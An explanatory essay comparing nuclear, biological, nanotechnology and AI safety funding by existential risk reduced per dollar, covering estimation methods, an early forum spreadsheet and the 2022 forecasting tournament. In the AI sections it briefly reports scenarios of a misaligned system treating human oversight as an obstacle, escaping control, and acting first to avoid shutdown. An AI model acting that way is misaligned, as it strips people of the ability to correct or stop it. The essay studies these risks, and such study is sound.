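# Comparing nuclear, biological, nanotechnology and AI interventions by existential risk reduced per dollar

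## The four risks and what is measured

Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or suffers a permanent, drastic loss of its future prospects. Governments, foundations and private donors pay for work to lower that chance. They can support nuclear arms control, biosecurity (preventing and containing dangerous outbreaks), nanotechnology safety and AI safety, among other fields. To decide whether to spend a limited budget on one field or several, a funder needs to estimate how much each dollar spent in each field would reduce the probability of the worst outcome. That estimate requires a definition of the worst outcome and a unit for small changes in its probability.

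### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

Most of the literature follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts two outcomes as existential catastrophes: the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for a good future. Extinction risk is the narrower category, in which every human dies. In other existential catastrophes, people survive but can never achieve most of what they might have. The examples in Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) include a war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever rising again, and an oppressive regime that uses new technology to rule the whole world permanently. She finds a definition by extinction alone too narrow, since such outcomes seem similarly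 bad.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. Writers disagree about how large that share must be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, lists one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of 10% of the world's population. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title (2022) restricts "existential risk" to human extinction, while most of the research also includes a collapse without recovery.

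Nuclear war shows why these boundaries should matter to a funder. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, estimate that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill about 6 billion people through famine. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but about 2 billion people would still be alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

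How much it matters that some people survive is partly a question of values. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and fill a future that might last a billion years. He believed most people would disagree. A funder who shares Parfit's view will value arms control mainly for the chance that it prevents extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Bostrom points out that anyone who claims such a collapse is likely needs to explain why humanity would not recover.

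### Who or what would cause each disaster

A nuclear war would begin with a decision by a government or a military officer, but that decision could rest on a mistake. Several countries keep large arsenals ready to launch within minutes, so a false alarm or an accident can grow into a full war when relations are tense. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recounts how a Soviet submarine captain, out of radio contact during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, mistook the US fleet's dummy depth charges for real ones and ordered a nuclear strike. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent. Most of the deaths in a large war would come later, from a nuclear winter in which smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Researchers dispute how much smoke would get there, and the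 US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes uncertainty building up at every step from the detonations to the food supply. Money in this field pays for diplomacy between the major powers, and for advocacy to cut arsenals or take weapons off high alert. It can also pay for research into food that grows without sunlight, which would not prevent a war but could keep more people alive after one.

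Concern about biological risk centres on pathogens that people have altered or built. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic by itself could cause human extinction. An engineered one could come from a state weapons programme, a laboratory accident or a small group that wants mass death. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to kill everyone but its own few thousand members, tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve agent attacks. Such groups are rare, but the cost and skill needed to make a dangerous agent are falling. Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary* (2019), a guide for donors, lists interventions including disease surveillance, vaccines and other medical countermeasures, a stronger safety culture among biologists, and international biosafety norms that make accidental laboratory releases less likely.

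The nanotechnology risk in this comparison comes from atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology that would build products by placing atoms or molecules exactly. The best-known fear is grey goo, in which self-replicating machines consume the biosphere. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) stresses that someone would have to design such machines on purpose, and leaves open whether anyone could. It gives more weight to the danger that states or groups could develop new weapons and produce them quickly and cheaply from a very small industrial base. A donor could fund feasibility studies, policy research, or efforts to steer the technology's development in a safer direction.

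A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Developers could cause a disaster without anyone wanting it, by building a system that plans better than people do and then losing control of it. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's scenario, the system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and remake the Earth's environment for its own purposes, indifferent to whether people survive. Funding goes to technical research on making systems do what people want, training researchers, and work on regulation and international agreements. People could also misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen. An estimate can count that case under AI or under biology, but a funder who adds up both fields will count it twice if both estimates include it.

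The role of intent is disputed. In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering. It concluded, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that none of the three would plausibly kill everyone unless some actor was trying to. This is somewhat reassuring about accidents and escalation between states, but less so about AI, because a misaligned system could itself be the actor. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a system that had escaped human control could take as long as it needed.

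### Basis points and marginal dollars

Projects can reduce these risks but not eliminate them, so we measure the expected reduction a funder buys. This is the probability of existential catastrophe without the project minus the probability with it, averaged over the project's chances of success and failure. As an invented example, suppose that $100 million of arms-control work lowers the chance of a nuclear war this century by one percentage point, and that one such war in a hundred would end in extinction or permanent collapse. The expected reduction in existential risk is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points.

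That amount, 1 in 10,000, is called a basis point, a term bankers use for interest rates. It also appears in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a question that drew a long discussion among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Dividing an intervention's cost by the basis points of risk it removes gives the cost per basis point, here $100 million.

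The cost of reducing risk by one basis point depends heavily on which outcomes the funder counts. Suppose a $100 million project lowers the chance of nuclear war by one percentage point, or 100 basis points. If the funder counts all global catastrophes, and takes any nuclear war to be one, the project costs $1 million per basis point. If the funder counts only extinction, and believes that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the same project reduces the risk by a tenth of a basis point, which works out to $1 billion per basis point, a thousand times as much.

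Relative and absolute percentage cuts are also easy to confuse. A 1% cut in a 3% risk lowers it by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 basis points, whereas a cut of one percentage point lowers it by 100 basis points. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, an essay on the US government's willingness to pay, specifies that its "1%" means a relative cut.

A funder also needs to know how much risk the next, or marginal, dollar would remove, which may be much less than the average dollar has removed so far. If a field spends $1 billion and lowers risk by 10 basis points, the average cost is $100 million per basis point. If a further $100 million would lower risk by only 0.2 basis points, the marginal cost is $500 million per basis point. One participant in the discussion *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* thought the projects that donors already supported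 were very good value, but saw little hope of expanding them drastically at the same quality. Early money in a field tends to go to the best people and the most obvious gaps, so a large average return is weak evidence about the next grant.

### From basis points to life-years

Many funders also support ordinary health charities and would like to compare the two kinds of giving. For that they have to turn a change in probability into lives. With 8 billion people alive, a basis point of extinction risk corresponds to 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected deaths. Participants in the 2021 discussion tried this with a deliberately cautious price of $20 billion per basis point, and got $25,000 per life. To reach life-years, one more number is needed, the years that each life has left:

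cost per life-year = dollars per basis point ÷ (0.0001 × life-years at stake)

If the average person alive today has 40 years left to live, the life-years at stake are 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion, and the cost is $625 per life-year. Counting people not yet born makes the cost per life-year far lower. In a passage reprinted by 80,000 Hours, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasts about 10 million years, as long as a typical successful species. Bostrom assumed a billion people on Earth at a time for a billion years. He also gave a figure for a future in which most minds run on computers spread through space.

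| Whose lives count | Life-years at stake | Cost per life-year at $20 billion per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, 40 years each | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | $625 |
| Sagan's 500 trillion future people, 100 years each | 5 × 10¹⁶ | $0.004 |
| Bostrom's billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | $0.0002 |
| Bostrom's minds on computers | 10⁵⁴ | $2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

Every row uses the same price for the risk reduction. The cost per life also depends on a forecast of how long humanity would otherwise last and on the ethical assumption that a life that might never begin counts as much as one already under way. Greaves notes that this assumption follows naturally from totalism, the view that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, and that it is much less clear what follows from views on which only the effects on particular people matter. At $25,000 per life, a funder who counts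 only the living would do better with malaria prevention, which the 2021 participants estimated to cost around $5,000 per life. A funder who accepts even Sagan's figure would find the risk reduction many thousands of times more cost-effective than the malaria charity.

The conversion matters less for comparing the four fields than those numbers suggest. If a basis point of extinction risk means the same thing in each field, every price is divided by the same number of life-years and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change if harm short of an existential catastrophe is also counted. Suppose the war that the invented arms-control project helps to prevent would kill 6 billion people. A one-percentage-point drop in the chance of that war saves 60 million expected lives among people now living, compared with 800,000 for one basis point of extinction risk. A funder who cares mostly about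 the present generation could therefore rank nuclear work well above its place on existential risk alone.

### Why the biggest risk may not be the best buy

The amount of risk reduced per dollar depends on the size of the risk and the share of it that the dollar removes, so the field with the largest risk is not necessarily the best place to give. That share depends on how hard the problem is and how much others already spend on it. 80,000 Hours calls these three considerations scale, solvability and neglectedness.

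An example from the *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* discussion shows how work on a very small risk can reduce more existential risk per dollar than work on a large one. In the example, the chance of extinction by asteroid this century is one in a million, and a $100,000 project removes a tenth of it. That is a reduction of a thousandth of a basis point, at a cost of $100 million per basis point. For a second risk, with a chance of one in ten, $1 billion removes a thousandth of the danger, which is a whole basis point. The asteroid project is therefore ten times as cost-effective. But the entire asteroid risk is only a hundredth of a basis point, so a funder with $1 billion would soon have nothing left to buy there, while the larger risk leaves more room for spending.

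Funding a neglected field is not necessarily cost-effective either. Open Philanthropy found only a few small nonprofits working explicitly on atomically precise manufacturing, so a modest grant would have been large relative to the field. But it was also highly uncertain how to weigh the risks of speeding up the technology against the benefits, and a donor who cannot tell whether speeding it up or slowing it down is safer may increase the risk. The difficulty extends beyond nanotechnology. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a review of groups that work on such risks in general, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had no strong understanding of how additional funding would reduce risk.

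## Turning a sum of money into a change in risk

Nobody can measure how much a grant lowers existential risk. A randomised trial would need many copies of the world, some with the grant and some without. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) rules out trials for that reason and considers estimating the chance of success at each step between the money and the outcome. It warns that people who make these estimates may end up not trusting them.

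There are two common ways to estimate how much a sum of money reduces existential risk. A bottom-up estimate takes one project and multiplies the probabilities of each step between funding it and lowering risk. A top-down estimate starts with a field's total risk and spending, then uses an assumption about how risk falls as spending grows.

### Bottom-up: following one project

The core of a bottom-up estimate is a single product:

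expected reduction = risk × share of it the project addresses × chance of success × cut if the project succeeds

Suppose a hypothetical $10 million campaign has a 2% chance of getting an international standard of laboratory safety adopted. Suppose also that engineered pathogens carry a 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century, that laboratory accidents account for a tenth of that risk, and that the standard would cut the accident risk by 5%. The expected reduction is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000001, or one in a million. That is a hundredth of a basis point, so the campaign costs $1 billion per basis point of risk reduced.

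The $10 million most likely achieves nothing, but in the 2% of cases where the campaign succeeds, it removes half a basis point of risk. Errors in the inputs multiply, so if each of the four numbers is three times too high, the estimated reduction is 81 times too high and the true cost is $81 billion per basis point.

The simple product omits the chance that a project does harm. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the campaign antagonises governments and raises the accident risk by 5%. The expected reduction then halves, and the price of the same reduction doubles to $2 billion. If the chance of that backlash were 3%, the campaign would raise existential risk on average and would not be worth funding at any price.

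In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, modelled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects that could do harm as well as good. She gave each one a chance of having any effect, a chance that the effect would be good, a size for the benefit and a size for the harm. Two of the projects differ only in the chance that an effect would be good. At 90%, the project removes an expected 1.6 basis points of risk per $1 billion, or about $625 million per basis point. At 55%, it removes 0.8, or $1.25 billion per basis point. Duffy chose these inputs herself, so they aren't evidence about real projects, but they show how much the result can depend on the chance that an effect is good, which many estimates leave out.

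### What would have happened anyway

The price of $1 billion per basis point is correct only if nobody else would have paid for the campaign. If there is a 60% chance that another donor would have paid for it, the funder's money has only a 40% chance of making a difference, and the price rises to $2.5 billion per basis point.

Even that correction is incomplete, because the other donor still has $10 million. If the donor spends it on an equally good biosecurity project, the funder has in effect paid for that project too and the price falls back to $1 billion, whereas the higher price stands if the money goes to an art museum. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which describes the model behind its 2026 Cross-Cause Fund, calls this crowding out of other funders "funging". It should matter less in small fields, where nobody else is likely to step in, and more in well-funded ones, where several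 grant-makers could make the same grant. Data on what other funders would have done are scarce, so the correction is usually a guess.

The estimate needs a similar correction for timing. Cotton-Barratt, who worked on research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the average value of research would be the right figure only if work left undone today could never be done later. Usually somebody does it later, so the funding only makes it happen sooner. Suppose governments would have adopted the laboratory standard ten years later without the campaign, and the accident risk is the same in every year of the century. The campaign then lowers the risk for ten years instead of a hundred, and the cost rises from $1 billion to $10 billion per basis point.

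### Effects outside the chain

A bottom-up estimate counts only the path the estimator wrote down. The laboratory campaign might also train people who later run better campaigns, or show other funders which governments will listen. Duffy's model includes only first-order effects of this kind of spending, which she lists as a limitation.

Some indirect effects, including harms, can be added with more work. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) develops a method for valuing research that reduces uncertainty about the size of a global catastrophic risk or about which remedies work. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with preparing foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria fed on natural gas. A government that knows such foods exist might fear nuclear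 winter less and keep a larger arsenal, so the paper reduces the foods' estimated benefit in a nuclear war by an average of 4% in one version of its model and 0.4% in the other.

Leaving out indirect effects may do little harm for a project with a concrete product. It matters much more for training researchers or studying which risks deserve attention, where nearly all the benefit is indirect. A strict bottom-up estimate could put the value of that work near zero because nobody can specify the steps by which it reduces risk.

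### Top-down: starting from the whole field

Top-down estimates avoid the need to name a path. The most widely used version is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which turns scale, solvability and neglectedness into quantities that multiply together. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, writes out the terms:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
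- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. 80,000 Hours scores solvability by asking what fraction of the remaining problem would disappear if deliberate effort on it doubled.

Suppose a hypothetical field spends $1 billion over a decade on a 1% risk, and doubling that spending would cut the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. The second billion would then reduce the risk by 10 basis points, at an average cost of $100 million per basis point.

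The average conceals a rising price, because the best opportunities go first. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of spending buys the same reduction. If S is the field's spending over the decade, the reduction from raising it above $1 billion is

reduction in basis points = 10 × log₂(S ÷ $1 billion)

and the slope of that curve gives the price of the next small reduction:

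marginal price per basis point = S × ln 2 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.069 × S

The marginal cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point is about $69 million when spending is at $1 billion and about $139 million when it reaches $2 billion.

| Field's spending over the decade | Remaining risk | Marginal price per basis point | Average price over the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.0% | $69 million | n/a |
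| $2 billion | 0.9% | $139 million | $100 million |
| $4 billion | 0.8% | $277 million | $200 million |
| $8 billion | 0.7% | $555 million | $400 million |

A funder with a large budget would therefore want to switch to another field once reducing risk cost less there. The curve can't continue forever, because ten doublings, to about $1 trillion, would bring the risk to zero. If each doubling instead removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the second would remove 9 basis points instead of 10, and the risk would never reach zero.

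### Why returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt offers a theoretical reason for the assumption. Suppose a field has many separate problems, some of which take a hundred or even ten thousand times as much work as others, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. People solve the easy ones first. If about as many problems cost around $1 million each as cost around $10 million each, solving the second group brings about the same total benefit for ten times the money. Each tenfold increase in spending then buys about as much progress as the previous one, and the same is true of each doubling.

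Ordinary research provides some evidence for logarithmic returns. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while the resources going into drug development grew exponentially. But Cotton-Barratt also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler on the number of first-rate contributors to a field, which found the logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. If total progress grows with the square root of spending, returns diminish more slowly, and the invented field's marginal price would rise from about $83 million to $117 million over the same doubling of spending, instead of from $69 million to $139 million.

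So the shape of the curve changes the price only modestly within one doubling. A more serious problem is that the argument excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because progress there comes in a jump. AI safety could be such a field if a single technical idea made advanced systems safe. The assumption also can't be tested directly for existential risk, because nobody can count averted extinctions the way they can count approved drugs.

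### The number that somebody has to guess

The cut in risk from doubling resources affects the price much more than the shape of the curve does. When 80,000 Hours adopted its current definition of solvability, it suggested that doubling the resources might reduce the damage by 10–100% where progress is easy and by an additional 1% where it is slow. If progress in the invented field had been slow, with a cut of 1% instead of 10%, its average price would have been $1 billion per basis point instead of $100 million.

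Denkenberger and colleagues had to guess this number for AI safety. They expected about 500 researchers to be working on the problem by the time dangerous systems arrive, and assumed that doubling the work would avert between 0.1% and 10% of the bad scenarios. Their mean of 3% works out to an average of 0.006% per added researcher. Under logarithmic returns, the first researcher added averts about 1.4 times the average, the same ratio as between $100 million and $69 million in the invented field. They also assumed that each new researcher eventually leads to 2.3 entrants in total, including the original one. Multiplied together, these mean values imply that a career costing $6 million averts about 0.02% of the bad scenarios. They concede that the extra recruits would need salaries too. Paying those salaries in full would cancel the gain from recruiting them.

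Their central assumption spans a hundredfold range, so their estimate of the cost of reducing risk does too. Jones's economic model in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* estimates how much a whole society should spend, and its result also depends on how effective the spending is.

Solvability may differ less between fields than scale and neglectedness do. The scoring tables at 80,000 Hours allow scale to vary by eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), neglectedness by six and solvability by four. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that solvability spans only two or three orders of magnitude for problems people spend time analysing. If so, a top-down ranking will mostly reflect how large a risk is and how little anyone spends on it. *Against neglectedness* objects that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

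The objection is a good one for very small fields. Under the logarithmic formula, the marginal price is proportional to spending, so it approaches zero as spending does. To limit this problem, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million a year already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. It also warns that much useful work may come from people with other aims. For example, few institutes study the causes of ageing, but general biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress on ageing. Where others have already tried the promising ideas, doubling the small deliberate effort will achieve less than the formula predicts.

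### When no good project exists

A top-down estimate can make a field look cheap even when it has nothing worth funding. Suppose a nanotechnology disaster has a 0.01% chance (one basis point) of ending humanity's prospects, and the field spends $1 million on preventing it. If doubling that spending would cut the risk by a tenth, the second million would buy a tenth of a basis point. That is $10 million per basis point, a tenth of the average price in the larger invented field. But this price depends on the assumed cut of a tenth. If every available proposal is useless, the second million buys nothing, and if some of them speed up a dangerous technology, it may do harm.

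Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* makes the general point that a cause can score well on scale, tractability and neglectedness and still contain projects that do more harm than good. Rethink Priorities also notes that returns diminish at the level of particular interventions, so a field-wide average from past years may describe opportunities that others have already funded.

Marginal figures are hard to get even when the results can be counted, as with hens in cages. In the comments on the first payments from Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, Duffy explained how she had estimated the number of hens that campaigns against battery cages help per dollar. The available figures were averages for past spending, so she took one for 2015–2024 and cut it by 70% to allow for diminishing returns. She called the 70% a rough guess.

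It therefore helps to estimate the effect of the same spending both ways. Suppose the top-down marginal price in the laboratory campaign's field is $69 million per basis point. At that price, $10 million should remove about 0.14 basis points, fourteen times the bottom-up estimate. For the two estimates to agree, the campaign's chance of success would have to be 29% instead of 2%. If no campaign in the field has a chance close to 29%, then either the field's other projects are much better than this one, or much of its value lies in indirect effects, or the assumed cut in risk from doubling the field's spending is too large. Investigating these possibilities is more useful to the funder than averaging the two prices.

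When the top-down and bottom-up estimates disagree, people differ over which to trust. NunoSempere preferred the top-down approach for AI safety researchers because the effect of the whole community is large enough to grasp intuitively, while the chance that one researcher prevents a catastrophe is too small. This preference is reasonable when the money would add more people like those already in the field. The bottom-up estimate seems more informative for an unusual project or a field with no record of useful work.

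### The 2011 Felicifia spreadsheet

The engineer David Denkenberger, later the lead author of the study on resilient foods, made an early attempt to put several existential risks on one scale. He posted a spreadsheet to Felicifia, an online forum about utilitarianism, under the name Recumbent (2011) and the title *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*. It covered grey goo, the singularity (a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence), asteroids, physics experiments that go disastrously wrong, and ordinary causes such as the loss of species.

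His method was top-down. Where he had little direct information about a risk, he scaled cost-effectiveness up with the expected damage and down with the effort already going into the problem. Users could instead divide by the square root of the effort. Dividing by effort corresponds to logarithmic returns, and dividing by its square root corresponds to the square-root returns that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields. Recumbent shaded a cell grey if its value was uncertain by more than a factor of ten and red if by more than ten orders of magnitude.

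Four risks came out as "clear winners": physics disasters, the singularity, grey goo and an asteroid large enough to cause extinction. Working towards a good singularity ranked above everything except preventing a physics experiment from destabilising empty space, which would destroy far more than the Earth. He took the chance of a physics disaster to be one in 50 million, from a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, and the chance of a bad singularity to be 1%. The physics disaster ranked higher despite being 500,000 times less likely because the ranking depended heavily on how much each disaster would destroy.

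Later in the thread, Recumbent claimed that even with a probability of 1%, work on the singularity beat every other charity by about 20 orders of magnitude, except work on physics disasters and extinction-sized asteroids. He didn't list grey goo as an exception, although his first post had put it among the winners, so it's unclear whether he meant the gap to apply to grey goo too.

A forum member called rehoot said the cost, the likelihood and the chance of fixing the problem all seemed arbitrary in the entry on destabilising space, and gave the resulting ratio no credence. After looking further, rehoot found other probabilities arbitrary or inaccurate too, and proposed low, medium and high values for each input, with sources. Recumbent agreed that a range would be a good next step, but said that many people think some of these disasters are impossible, so the low estimate would be zero,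 which he considered unhelpful. Even a zero would have shown readers which results depended on the disaster being possible. Recumbent's main defence was that the priorities hold as long as the analysis is wrong by less than ten orders of magnitude.

That defence works only if the gap of 20 orders of magnitude reflects the risks themselves, but nearly all of it comes from one assumption about the future. Recumbent gave a 1% chance to a future of conscious computer minds and a 10% chance to one in which humanity captures all of the Sun's energy output. He calculated that the same energy could support 10¹⁶ times as many computer minds as human ones, which led him to expect at least 10³⁰ future minds. Dividing 10³⁰ by the about 10¹⁰ people alive today gives 10²⁰, the whole of the claimed lead.

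The other inputs barely affect a gap of that size. Lowering the probability of a bad singularity from 1% to one in a million would still leave a gap of 16 orders of magnitude. He reports that replacing effort with its square root changed the result by only a couple of orders of magnitude.

Östman (2010) did the same multiplication the year before in a Felicifia post, *Existential risk reduction cost effectiveness*. He started with a published estimate that searching for dangerous asteroids yields 0.4 happy life-years per dollar, and raised it to 4 × 10¹⁵ by allowing for a 1% chance that people settle the surrounding cluster of galaxies.

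Like the conversion to life-years, multiplying every extinction risk by the same number of future minds does not change their ranking. In 2022, Denkenberger and colleagues avoided that number by expressing every loss as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential. In their model, resilient foods were 3 to 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety, depending on the version and on how much had already been spent on the foods. This comparison differs from the one in 2011, but ordinary errors in the inputs could overturn a lead of that size.

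Once the number of future minds cancels, the ranking can depend on the choice of formula, which makes a difference of a "couple orders of magnitude". Suppose one field addresses a 0.1% risk of extinction and spends $1 million, while another addresses a 10% risk and spends $1 billion. Dividing risk by spending makes the small field ten times as cost-effective, but dividing by the square root of spending makes the large one about three times as cost-effective. The probabilities matter just as much, and they are hardest to estimate when people cause the disaster. In a reply to Östman, a member called Arepo argued that asteroid defence is relatively concrete, whereas the risk of nuclear or biological war depends on how societies and a few key individuals interact. Arepo thought nobody could model those interactions.

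## How likely each catastrophe is

Both kinds of estimate depend on the probability of the disaster itself. None of these disasters has ever happened, so people can't calculate that probability from past cases. Instead, they extrapolate from smaller events, survey experts, run forecasting tournaments, or rely on one careful person's judgement.

### Where the probabilities come from

Extrapolation works best for natural epidemics, which have a long history. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes forecasters who used that history to estimate the yearly chance that a disease kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Their most common answer was a little over 0.3%, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. Their final forecasts were three to six times lower, at around 8% in one group and 4% in another, mainly because they judged that better medicine had reduced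 the risk.

The nuclear record is much shorter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that some forecasters counted no nuclear catastrophes in 77 years, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two. Some applied the rule of three: if an event has not happened in n years, one can be 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3 ÷ n. For 77 years the ceiling is 3.9% a year, which would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely. A yearly chance of almost zero fits the same record equally well. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis add some information, but using them requires a judgment about how close each one came to catastrophe. Estimating the chance of extinction from past wars or outbreaks requires a further assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, which power-law models supply.

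Surveys, such as one at an Oxford conference in 2008, draw on people who know how a disaster might unfold, but the answers depend heavily on the wording and format of the questions. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Another expert panel recently put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% or less. The two panels probably had very different events in mind. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude, according to a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An institute employee replied that people used to working with probabilities were probably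 less affected, but the institute hadn't tested them.

A forecasting tournament adds discussion and prize money. But nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and questions about 2100 can't be settled for decades. Organisers can instead pay participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. People who are good at this may or may not know much about the risk itself.

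The best-known individual estimates are in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). One person can apply the same definition to every risk, but readers cannot check how Ord got from the evidence to a figure such as one in ten.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The most systematic attempt so far to estimate these risks ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts on existential risk and related fields, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and finally showed everyone what other groups had written. Participants could revise their forecasts after each stage, and they typically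 spent dozens of hours in total (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*).

The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. It left catastrophe and extinction caused by pathogens out of the group discussions because it feared that participants would come up with dangerous ideas and write them down. Instead, it asked about these risks in private surveys before and after the tournament. Only seven biology experts completed the second survey.

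The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar compare the tournament's figures with Ord's, but warn that Ord's run to 2120 and cover all existential catastrophes, not only extinction.

| Risk | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts in the field | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts in the field | Existential catastrophe: Ord |
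|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | – | – | – | – | – |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

The row for nanotechnology is blank because neither the tournament nor Ord gave it a separate figure. This doesn't mean the risk is zero, but funders have no comparable figure to use in a cost-effectiveness estimate.

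The superforecasters and the experts disagree about the level of nearly every risk, but both put the extinction risk from AI at a little over five times the risk from nuclear weapons. They disagree much more about how AI compares with engineered pathogens. The superforecasters consider AI 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while the experts consider it only three times as likely.

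The expert columns require some caution because each row comes from a different group: about 30 specialists in AI, 13 in nuclear weapons and seven in biology. The biology experts' 1% is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%, but Williams reports that when the institute pooled the experts from every field, they rated biology the least likely of the three to cause extinction. With only seven biology experts, a couple of different answers could also have moved their median a long way.

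### Why discussion did not settle it

Few experts or superforecasters changed their minds after four months of argument. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data and disagreed about events that had never happened. Experts' forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe were twice as high as superforecasters', and their forecasts of extinction from nuclear weapons were seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

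The dispute about AI was partly about whether very capable systems would arrive in time to matter. To measure how much this contributed, the institute later asked forecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, superforecasters raised their forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it must have other causes. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that a system might use up resources that people need, or act first to avoid being shut down.

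Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the continued disagreement puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events could have proved them wrong.

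The choice of participants may matter as much as their reasoning. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about the end of the world. The superforecasters also had weaknesses. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled that many others dismissed recent progress as hype. He also noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning.

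### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

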